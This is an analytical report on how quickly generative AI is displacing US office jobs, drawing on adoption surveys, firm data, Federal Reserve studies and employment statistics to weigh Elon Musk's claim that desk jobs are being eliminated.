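Even if an AI agent could run a company's payroll, the payroll clerks would all keep their jobs until their employer gave it access to the records, rearranged the work and decided to manage with fewer people. Musk's claim about speed depends on how long that takes. The best figures come from the United States, where about two in five workers use generative AI for their jobs. But the workforce as a whole spends only about 5% of its working hours using it, and very few firms report that AI has reduced their staff.

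### Many users, few hours

The Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, has included questions about generative AI since August 2024. The share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33 per cent then to 45 per cent in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey, puts the share at 40.5 per cent in August 2026. A fall over one quarter may be chance, but adoption does not seem to be accelerating.

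These figures count anyone who uses generative AI for work at all, and regular use is less common. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), based on a survey with the polling firm Ipsos, found that three in ten workers use AI at work at least weekly. It also found that 54 per cent of white-collar workers use it at least monthly, compared with 21 per cent of blue-collar workers, which fits Musk's view that AI will reach desk jobs first.

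In August, American workers spent 5.3 per cent of their working time using generative AI, and it saved them 2.1 per cent. In a 40-hour week, that averages about two hours of use and 50 minutes saved per worker, including those who don't use AI. Users alone averaged roughly five hours of use and two hours saved.

The savings are also very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, found that 9 per cent of workers save at least eight hours a week and account for more than half of all the hours saved. An employer can more easily cut a post when five people in one office each save eight hours, which adds up to a full working week, than when 50 people each save 50 minutes.

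Epoch AI came closest to measuring replacement in *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), for which it asked 1,106 employed adults in July about ten common tasks. Twenty per cent said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. That is a lot of people, but each may have handed over only one small task. Workers were most likely to hand over the whole task in software design, and even there only 10 per cent of those who do such work had done so.

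| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job at all | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Workers who use AI at work at least weekly | About 30% | Summer 2026 |
| Workers who say AI has taken over a task they or their team gave to another person | 20% | July 2026 |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Working hours saved | 2.1% | August 2026 |

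The figure for hours includes only the time people spend with AI, not the time agents spend working on their own. Someone who spends five minutes giving an agent a day's work adds only five minutes to the total. As agents spread, the share of hours could stay low while AI does much more of the work.

### One firm in four

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18 per cent. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a jump caused by the new wording rather than by a sudden increase in AI use.

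On the broader question, the share rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates a recent average of 40.7 per cent, up from around 30 per cent in February. (Later figures may be harder to compare, because since 19 October the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.)

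Firms are adopting AI slightly faster than they planned. Between December and May, 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the share using it in autumn is slightly higher. A year earlier, adoption had matched firms' plans (Federal Reserve, 2026).

These percentages count a café with three staff the same as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, but that those firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. The second figure is not the share of workers who use AI, because many employees of those firms never use it, and some people use a chatbot at firms that have not formally adopted one.

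Of the firms that said they used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, and two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks. Among all firms, 2.0 per cent said AI had reduced their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3 per cent said it had increased it.

That is poor support for Musk's statement that desk jobs "are being eliminated" already, but the question could easily miss reduced hiring. If AI lets a firm with 100 employees handle new orders without hiring the ten more people it would otherwise have needed, its employment hasn't changed, so it may well report no effect.

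The working paper also found that firms were more likely to report lower employment if they had put AI into more business functions and invested more in their operations. Once the researchers accounted for that, the number of tasks for which workers used AI made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the number of people using chatbots is a poor early warning of job losses.

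*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. They made that forecast early in 2026, before AI's largest gains of the year on tests of whole projects, and it could prove much too low. Still, employers planning to close their offices would have predicted far larger cuts.

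### What usage records count

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, so they don't have to rely on people's memory. Anthropic publishes such records as the Anthropic Economic Index. It classes a conversation as automation if the person hands over a task with little input, such as "translate this document", or only sends back corrections. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 52 per cent of conversations on its chatbot website as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. Claims Journal (2025) reported a much higher automation share, 77 per cent, for companies that connect their own software to Anthropic's model, Claude.

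Better models did not immediately push these figures up. In February 2026, Anthropic found slightly more augmentation than before on both the website and the direct connection. But people were also moving to agents, which chat records don't fully capture. In the index's June report, Anthropic found that producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but only one instruction from a person in Claude Code, its programming agent.

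The records count conversations, so they can't show what share of a job AI does, or whether anyone did the task before. A shopkeeper who asks for a translation may never have paid a translator. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, add that studies of chat logs tend to assign conversations to activities found in many occupations. A request to summarise a document could come from a lawyer or a payroll clerk.

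### From a capable model to an empty desk

Anthropic has estimated that language models could in theory handle 94 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but found that actual use covers only a fraction of what is feasible. The company thinks such gaps may persist for years, according to City AM's *Anthropic*.

The agent first needs access to the timesheets, the staff records and the payroll program. Programmers might once have spent months connecting these systems. An agent that can operate a screen can use them as the clerks do, which is the point Musk made about call centres. This is probably where agents save the most time. The clerks still have to write down the exceptions they know only from memory.

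Security and legal liability come next, and agents may make this step longer. A chatbot that drafts a bad email does little harm if a clerk reads it first, but an agent that can change bank details could send somebody's salary to a fraudster, and the employer would still owe it. The Real-Time Population Survey shows this kind of caution. Measures of exposure to AI predict that 61 per cent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but only 16.8 per cent do. Equitable Growth notes that use falls well short of predictions in occupations centred on sensitive records.

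Then the employer has to redesign the work. Even if AI saves each of the five clerks 24 hours a week, no job disappears until someone regroups the remaining work so that two people can do it, retrains them, and agrees with them on who covers for whom. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved this kind of reorganisation. An AI agent can propose a new rota, but the finance director and the head of personnel still have to agree to it.

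The employer also has to check the results, perhaps by running the old and new methods side by side for several paydays. Agents need fewer instructions but produce more for people to read. In Epoch AI's survey, workers used 66 per cent of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, but about one AI-assisted task in six took longer than before. Some of the checking also falls on other people. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), which describes the Anthropic interviews, heavy users at some companies sent the IT department seven pages of AI-written instructions, which took much longer to understand than the few seconds needed to send them.

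Finally, the people who know how much time AI saves may have no reason to reveal it. One executive in the interviews found that staff were hiding the time they saved because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking the dog. Managers whose standing depends on the size of their team have a similar motive. Agents don't change this, though competition might, as Musk expects. Rougeot argues in *Will AI take everyone's job?* that the effect on jobs will come from millions of separate choices by people and firms, which governments can influence.

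Even if AI takes over work overnight, the number of jobs can take years to fall, depending on how employers cut staff. A company with 500 payroll clerks that needs only 200 could lay off 300 in a month. If it only stops replacing clerks who leave, and 15 per cent of the remaining clerks leave each year, it will take between five and six years to reach 200. At 30 per cent a year, as in a call centre with high turnover, it will take about two and a half years.

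### A hiring freeze and a reversal

So far, employers have mostly used AI to slow hiring rather than to replace current staff. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies Anthropic interviewed said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described somebody losing a job because AI had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent after an AI agent began checking documents against its approval rules. Nine companies reduced outsourcing, so some of the lost work was at other firms.

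These are Anthropic's customers, and probably more advanced than most. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. That interest doesn't obviously explain a finding of few layoffs. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, also reports hiring less. Its finance chief told investors in October that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people." The company kept the savings, whereas the demand argument would require it to use them to employ more people.

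A hiring freeze is also easier to carry out and to undo. Neely notes that it needs no announcement or consultation, and nobody is there to object. An employer that has overestimated AI can start hiring again without apologising to anyone.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest employers, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs, and offered the staff their jobs back. The bot may well have handled its calls competently, but the bank misjudged how much work remained, which it could not have learned from testing the bot.

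### Coding, where the steps are shortest

Rogan gave programming as his example in the interview, and Musk agreed. Programming is the best place to look for such rapid change, because most of the obstacles found in the payroll office are smaller there. The code is already in one place where an agent can read it. Automatic tests catch many mistakes, and an engineer can usually undo a bad change. Engineers also tend to choose their own tools. About 80 per cent of computer programmers use generative AI at work, compared with 7.6 per cent of receptionists and information clerks.

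Adoption has been very fast. Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code contributed in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which cites a securities filing.

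Anthropic's 90 per cent figure measures how much of the code AI writes, not how much of an engineer's job it does. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google also has AI write most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's figure measures human involvement in code changes, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 90 per cent.

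Engineers instead do work that looks a lot like management. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that engineers' code contributions rose fivefold in six months. The share of employees' Claude sessions spent on supervision, such as building tools to monitor agents, rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Even technical staff who manage nobody spent 16 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

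People now slow the agents down. Waiting for a person accounted for 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. In a ten-hour session, the agent would work for two hours and wait for eight, so removing the person would make the session five times as fast. This fits Musk's comparison to a spreadsheet with one human cell, and it gives employers an incentive to remove the person. Yet even a very enthusiastic employer of AI, with early access to the best models, has so far decided that it can't. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

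Anthropic hasn't stopped hiring either. It has more than 3,500 employees, and when AI took over writing short texts for its website, the team responsible moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. A fast-growing company can find people new work more easily than a payroll department can. But Anthropic's managers now put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise when they hire. The junior share of its technical hires fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent by the time of the report, and the number of open junior posts has plummeted since December.

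Adverts for software jobs on the American site Indeed fell by about 70 per cent between early 2022 and mid-2025, but higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom probably explain more of the drop than AI does. Most of it came before 2024, when AI could do little more than suggest the next few lines of code.

Coding therefore supports Musk on how fast AI can take over tasks, but much less on how fast it removes jobs. It may also be a poor guide to the pace in other desk jobs. A payroll office has no automatic test to catch a dispute that was settled unfairly, and a payment is harder to undo than a change to a program.

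### Eighty-six years to replace the switchboard

The telephone exchange is a useful precedent because machines eventually took over the operator's main task completely, as Musk expects AI to do with desk work. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. AT&T began converting its own exchanges in 1919 and replaced the last manual one in 1978. Generative AI has spread much faster by one measure, reaching about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. But that measure counts everyone who uses AI, whether or not it has taken over any of their work. By 1940, automatic exchanges had taken over the operator's work for more than half of the American network, and no survey suggests that AI has done anything similar to office work.

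Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T began automating only after it had adapted both the switch and a business built around operators. The delay had little to do with whether the switch worked. Customers needed dial telephones and had to learn to use them. At first the equipment paid for itself only in large cities, so AT&T automated smaller places after the equipment improved or their networks grew.

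AI removes some of these reasons for delay. An employer doesn't need to put a new device on every customer's wall, and a small office can rent the same AI agent as a large one. But employers still have to rebuild their businesses around AI, which is the main reason to doubt that desk jobs will disappear as quickly as AI improves. AT&T's conversion took 59 years once it had started, so even a process four times as fast would take about 15 years.

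Telephone operators who lost their jobs suffered lasting harm, but young women entering work found other jobs. It probably helped these newcomers that AT&T automated one city at a time, while typing pools were growing. Employers in every city can adopt software in the same year, and the offices that might otherwise hire newcomers are likely to be using it too.

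## Are desk jobs disappearing?

Office employment in the United States has fallen by about 2 per cent in the three and a half years since the spring of 2023, although the rest of the economy has kept growing. Economists disagree about how much of the fall AI has caused.

Even a small fall is unusual, because finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services normally add jobs steadily except in recessions, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs and skills, calls these industries the white-collar core. Like other white-collar statistics, job counts for these industries only approximate the number of desk jobs. They leave out office staff in other industries, such as a hospital's payroll clerk.

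### 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that wants to help American workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, write that the report found white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They also cite its finding that white-collar employment is 1.5 million below its 2005 to 2019 trend.

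The first figure is the difference between two employment counts, but the second depends on a projection. The researchers extended the 2005–19 trend to the present, where it reaches about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracted the actual number, about 31.9 million. The result is very sensitive to the trend's growth rate. For example, a hypothetical industry might have 30 million jobs at the end of 2019 and 31.9 million seven years later. If it had been growing by 1.5 per cent a year before then, the trend would reach 33.3 million, a shortfall of 1.4 million jobs. If it had been growing by 1 per cent, the shortfall would be only about 260,000.

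The older trend also comes from a time when the American labour force was growing. The labour force has hardly grown since January 2026, so white-collar employment might well have fallen below that trend even without AI.

The starting month of the first figure matters too. April 2023 came soon after a pandemic hiring boom and only five months after the launch of ChatGPT. As late as that September, fewer than 4 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, so it can hardly explain the first part of the decline. The researchers themselves caution that higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom may account for some of the gap. (Their subtitle, which begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is more confident.)

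Their evidence on job adverts is harder to explain away. In industries that use AI widely, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, but it was almost unchanged across the broader economy. The effect is small. If 20 adverts in 100 were normally for entry-level jobs, between 18.4 and 19.4 would be now. But a general slump in hiring would not produce this difference between industries unless it reduced entry-level hiring more in those that use AI most. That could have happened at software companies, which use a lot of AI and also suffer when borrowing becomes expensive.

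RAISE US began with more than $500 million, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, all of which sell AI. The group exists to deal with job losses from AI, so it has a reason to look for missing jobs, but it describes them more cautiously than Musk does. Its researchers, writing with the institute's, said these workers are "not being hired in the first place" rather than being laid off.

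### Longer job searches

Unemployment can rise because more people lose their jobs or because unemployed people take longer to find work. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at s / (s + f). The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Workers who lose a job each month | Unemployed who find one each month | Unemployment rate | Average search |
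|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1% | 25% | 3.8% | 4 months |
| More job losses | 1.25% | 25% | 4.8% | 4 months |
| Slower hiring | 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 5 months |

The last two rows have the same unemployment rate, so the rate alone can't show whether employers are laying people off or have slowed hiring. But the official household survey covers many of the same people in consecutive months, so economists can count how many move into and out of unemployment.

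*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, one of the US central bank's regional banks, finds that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI is better able to do, especially among young workers. The difference is due to people from these occupations taking longer to find new jobs, rather than losing their jobs faster.

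Reduced hiring would produce this pattern. An accountant might leave a job for reasons unrelated to AI, then find that other firms have stopped filling vacancies. Most employers in Anthropic's interviews said they were hiring less, and hardly any had dismissed people because of AI.

In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) tried to work out how much of the national slowdown AI could explain. They found that job-finding fell more among workers from highly exposed occupations. The largest falls were among people with stable employment histories, who would normally find work again quickly. But there may be too few such people to affect the national rate much.

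To check this, the economists divided unemployed people into five groups by work history and AI exposure. The calculation, set out in a Richmond Fed appendix, multiplies the change in each group's job-finding rate since July 2023 by the group's average share of the unemployed, then adds a term for changes in the shares themselves. For example, if exposed workers are a fifth of the unemployed and their monthly job-finding rate falls by 8 percentage points while everyone else's falls by 2, exposed workers and everyone else each contribute 1.6 points to the overall fall, even though the rate for exposed workers fell four times as much.

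In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso attribute roughly half of the fall in job-finding to workers less exposed to AI, and conclude that AI exposure is an important factor but not the dominant one. AI probably accounts for well under half of the fall, because whatever slowed hiring for these workers must have affected more exposed workers too.

The Dallas Fed found that AI exposure was associated with falling employment only among younger workers, mostly because fewer of them were moving straight into jobs from outside the workforce. It did not find that unemployed people's job searches explained much of the decline, which is hard to reconcile with the Cleveland result. All three banks agree, though, that layoffs are not the main cause.

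### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University has been the most persistent source of evidence that AI has had little effect on jobs. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

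The lab's co-authors track the mix of jobs because large-scale automation by AI should shrink the share of people working in the jobs most at risk, they explained in an article for Brookings, a think tank. They found that the labour market was broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT appeared.

They measure the change with a dissimilarity index. They work out how much each occupation's share of all workers changed between the beginning and the end, add up the changes, counting rises and falls alike as positive, and halve the total. For example, if desk workers go from 50 to 47 per cent of the workforce, care workers go from 20 to 23 per cent, and everyone else stays at 30 per cent, the changes add up to 6 and the index is 3. This means three in every hundred workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

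By 2002, six years into what the lab treats as the internet era, the mix had shifted by about 7 percentage points on the index, according to a Stan Ventures blog post on the lab's 2025 edition. The shift since ChatGPT was about one point larger than at the same stage of earlier periods. The lab did not consider this a large difference, and Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* quotes it as saying that the faster change "predates the widespread introduction of AI in the workforce".

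This finding conflicts less with the Burning Glass figures than it appears to. The United States has about 159 million jobs, so if all 1.5 million missing office workers had taken other kinds of work, the index would have risen by just under one point. AI could therefore have caused the entire gap without pushing the index outside its normal range. The index would show an upheaval across the whole economy, which is roughly what Musk describes, but not the early years of a slower decline.

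The index also counts every change the same way, so a growing need for nurses in an ageing country raises it as much as a shrinking need for clerks.

### Why careful studies disagree

The lab's other result, that employment doesn't vary with AI use, does conflict with the Cleveland Fed's. Earlier studies also disagreed. In the summer of 2025, economists at the St. Louis Fed compared occupations and found a "striking correlation" (quoted in CFO Brew, 2025) between AI's prevalence and rising unemployment since 2022, though they stressed that it did not prove causation. At about the same time, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, sorted workers into five groups by exposure to AI and found little sign of trouble among the most exposed (EIG, 2025).

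Part of the difference comes from the choice of exposure measure. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* repeated the comparison with several measures. Unemployment had risen slightly faster among exposed workers on two that used language models to score occupations. The choice matters most for office work. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared five measures and found that they mostly agree about janitors, whose work is physical, and disagree more about occupations with higher average scores.

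Some measures of jobs' exposure to AI are based on what AI could do, and others on what people use it for. The Cleveland Fed based its measure on AI's capabilities. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), which relied partly on records of actual use, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers between late 2022 and early 2026. A measure based on capabilities counts medical secretaries as highly exposed, although few of them use AI, while one based on use gives more weight to programmers. Neither is plainly better. An employer can stop hiring secretaries because it expects AI to do their work soon, and people can use AI heavily without their employer needing fewer of them.

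Exposed workers also differ from other workers in ways that have nothing to do with AI. EIG found that they are better paid, more likely to have a degree and less likely to be unemployed, and that 70 per cent of the least exposed workers are men. A slump in one industry can therefore be mistaken for an effect of AI, or can obscure a real one.

A study that compares 2022 with a later year measures the combined effect of AI, higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring, all of which are concentrated in the same industries. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates hurt mortgage lenders and young software companies that rely on investors' money. At the same time, many technology companies were discovering that they had hired too many people during the pandemic.

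Time should help separate these explanations. A company that hired too many programmers in 2021 has had five years to correct the mistake, while AI's effects should grow as more employers use it. If the gap between workers exposed to AI and other workers keeps widening in late 2026 and 2027, over-hiring will become a much weaker explanation. Interest rates will be harder to rule out, because they are still high.

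### Denmark and Australia

Studies outside the United States can help because they cover different employers and different slumps. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish firms in 2023 and 2024 and found that adopting AI tools had no significant effect on wages or hours worked, according to Digital Applied (2026). Their study avoids some of the arguments about exposure because it compares workers who used the tools with workers who didn't, and both groups faced the same interest rates.

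There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. The tools of 2023 and 2024 were mostly chatbots, not agents. And a study of employed people can easily miss reduced hiring, since a firm that hires fewer people may not change the pay or hours of its existing staff.

Australia's employment department, DEWR, found that employment had grown more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. The ILO saw a similar pattern in the most exposed jobs in Southeast Asia. DEWR also found that routine office jobs were already declining before ChatGPT, and that people were not moving between occupations any faster than before. Office work has not collapsed in either place, but the earlier decline in routine jobs makes it hard to tell how much of the slowdown AI caused.

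### Pay and output

Employers could also respond to AI by paying workers less instead of employing fewer. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, think this is happening. They used records of conversations with Claude to divide 321 occupations into those more and less exposed to AI. They then compared the two groups from 2015 to 2025 using difference-in-differences, a method that measures how much more an affected group changed than an unaffected one. For example, if pay used to grow equally fast in both groups, but now grows by 2 per cent a year in the more exposed occupations and 5 per cent in the others, they would attribute the three-point difference to AI.

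The paper reports a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" in exposed occupations after 2023, and no detectable effect on employment. The 6.7 per cent seems to refer to lost pay, because the paper puts the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 per cent of a salary of about $72,000. Taken literally, the phrase would describe a much smaller effect, such as wage growth falling from 2 per cent to about 1.9 per cent.

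The result is hard to attribute to AI. The losses are concentrated among the lowest earners, with a fall of 24.3 per cent for service workers and no significant effect on top earners. Musk's forecast implies losses among lawyers and accountants instead. Losing almost a quarter of real pay growth, or of real pay, in about two years would also be extraordinary for any large group, so something else has probably affected the comparison.

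There may also be a problem with the wage data. Studies of pay in hundreds of occupations usually rely on an official American survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) questions how researchers use it to connect AI exposure with wage growth. Each year's estimates combine responses collected over three years, so the figures for May 2025 still include answers from November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. The survey is therefore good for comparing pay between occupations, such as accountants and plumbers, but poor at showing when pay in an occupation changed.

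Real pay is also falling for workers in general. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent in the year to November 2026, while prices rose by about 3.7 per cent. If a payroll clerk's salary buys less than it did last year, AI may not be the cause.

Productivity data provide more support for the idea that AI is changing office work. Eric Basmajian, a financial researcher, calculated that productivity in information, professional services and finance had grown by 5.0 per cent a year since 2022, compared with 2.2 per cent before. These industries use AI most but contain only about 15 per cent of jobs. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, cites the calculation from a Financial Times report and warns that the improvement may come from having fewer staff rather than producing more.

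Falling employment can't explain most of the productivity growth. Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus employment growth. White-collar employment has fallen by about 0.6 per cent a year, so for productivity to grow by 5 per cent a year, output must have grown by more than 4 per cent. AI may explain some of the productivity growth, though firms that had hired too many people would also become more productive as their workload grew to match their staff. Either way, the figures are some evidence against the argument that cheaper desk work will create more desk jobs, because customers have been buying a good deal more from these industries and the industries have not needed more people to supply it.

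The Financial Times also reported on what appears to be an internal Goldman Sachs analysis comparing AI exposure and unemployment across industries. According to Wilkins, it found that the two rose together outside the technology industry as well, in finance, telecommunications, technical services and administration. The finding outside technology is useful because over-hiring was worst in technology. But a comparison of whole industries has few data points, and finance is also among the industries most sensitive to interest rates.

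### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Large layoffs get far more attention than any of these studies. The office of Rep. Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, compiled a list of job cuts from 2025 that had some connection with AI. It includes more than 11,000 at the consulting firm Accenture, 4,000 to 6,000 planned by the computer maker HP, and 4,000 in customer support at the software company Salesforce.

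The connection between AI and the job cuts varies by company. Salesforce's stated reason was that AI tools could handle up to half of its work. IBM was planning layoffs as it moved its business towards AI and software, which is a change in what it sells and doesn't necessarily mean that AI was doing its employees' jobs. Accenture complained that it could not retrain people fast enough. HP's figure is a plan that runs to 2028. Because of these differences, a total of the companies' figures would have no clear meaning.

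Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, keeps a more systematic count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. From January to September 2025, employers attributed 17,375 cuts to AI and 208,227 to economic conditions, according to AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*. Another 293,753, about 17 times the number attributed to AI, were connected with the Department of Government Efficiency, the federal cost-cutting drive that Musk led for part of that year.

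But employers choose these reasons, and they have motives for giving the wrong ones. A chief executive who hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Another who has replaced people with AI may call it "restructuring" to avoid bad publicity. Employers can also be mistaken, as Commonwealth Bank was about its voice bot. Layoff counts also exclude jobs that employers leave empty, and most of the evidence of AI's effect on desk jobs points to those.

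In late September 2026, Berger called layoffs "really low", noting that new claims for unemployment benefit had been below 200,000 for two weeks running. Employers' AI-related job cuts over nine months of 2025 came to less than a tenth of the new claims in one of those weeks.

### The year after the interview

Musk told Rogan on 31 October 2025 that desk jobs "are being eliminated". The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment by industry every month, so comparing its figures for October 2025 and October 2026 is a way to test the claim over the following year.

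| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2,853,000 | 2,734,000 | −4.2% |
| Financial activities | 9,184,000 | 9,085,000 | −1.1% |
| Professional and business services | 22,335,000 | 22,604,000 | +1.2% |
| These three together | 34,372,000 | 34,423,000 | +0.1% |
| All other jobs | 124,036,000 | 124,870,000 | +0.7% |

The information sector, which includes software publishers, broadcasters and film studios, most closely resembles Musk's description. It lost one in 24 jobs within a year, without a recession. Finance shrank slowly. But professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting firms, added 269,000 jobs, offsetting the losses in both sectors.

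The total looks better because it is measured from October 2025, a low point for professional and business services. Since January 2025, the three industries have lost a combined 121,000 jobs. Some of the recent growth was in temporary staff, cleaning and security. The October figures are provisional, and the bureau has since cut its estimate of job growth in September and October by 78,000 across all industries. Further revisions could erase the small gain in the table, but they would have to be much larger to turn it into a rapid decline.

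The latest jobs report, published on 4 December, gives little support to Musk's claim. Total employment fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a rise of about 90,000, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported. But the survey can't reliably distinguish a monthly change of less than about 122,000 from zero, and Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) notes that no major industry changed much. The largest loss listed in Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, mostly hotels and restaurants. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the weak hiring with high interest rates and inflation.

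Unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent a year later. This could be because discouraged office workers stopped looking for jobs, and Rainey notes that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. But nearly all of that drop in the labour force appeared between December and January, when the bureau updates its population estimates, so much of it may be a statistical adjustment. Graduates aged 25 and over, who hold a large share of desk jobs, had an unemployment rate of 2.6 per cent in October.

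Some evidence also points to new jobs. The Economist ran the headline "The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here" in September 2026 (Burning Glass Institute, *In the news*). Manufacturing had added 101,000 jobs by October from a low in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and Rainey credits heavy investment in AI for the sector's recent growth. This is consistent with Musk's forecast of demand for people who do physical work, although few insurance clerks could take a job making electrical equipment without retraining.

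White-collar employment has fallen by about 0.6 per cent a year since April 2023, which is too slow to fit the word "lightning". If about 15 per cent of office workers leave their employers each year, as in the earlier payroll example, a complete hiring freeze would reduce the number of office workers by 15 per cent a year. The much smaller actual fall means that employers have been replacing roughly 96 of every 100 people who left. Even if AI caused the whole fall, it has so far taken the place of only about four of every 100 leavers.

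These figures mostly reflect hiring decisions made before the autumn's models came out, and a company may take a year or more to reorganise an office around a new model. The decline could still speed up sharply. If employers hired replacements for only half of the workers who left, white-collar employment would fall by about 2.4 million in the first year, or 200,000 a month, even without layoffs. A loss of that size would be obvious in the monthly jobs report almost immediately.

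## Are new entrants being shut out?

A loss of 200,000 office jobs would quickly show up in the monthly jobs report, but job prospects for people in their early twenties could worsen for years without changing the national figures much. This seems to have happened in the United States. Since late 2022, young people have held fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI, and graduates in the most exposed subjects have started on lower earnings. Yet unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, and economists disagree about how much of the decline in young people's jobs and earnings is due to AI.

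### Why the young might be hit first

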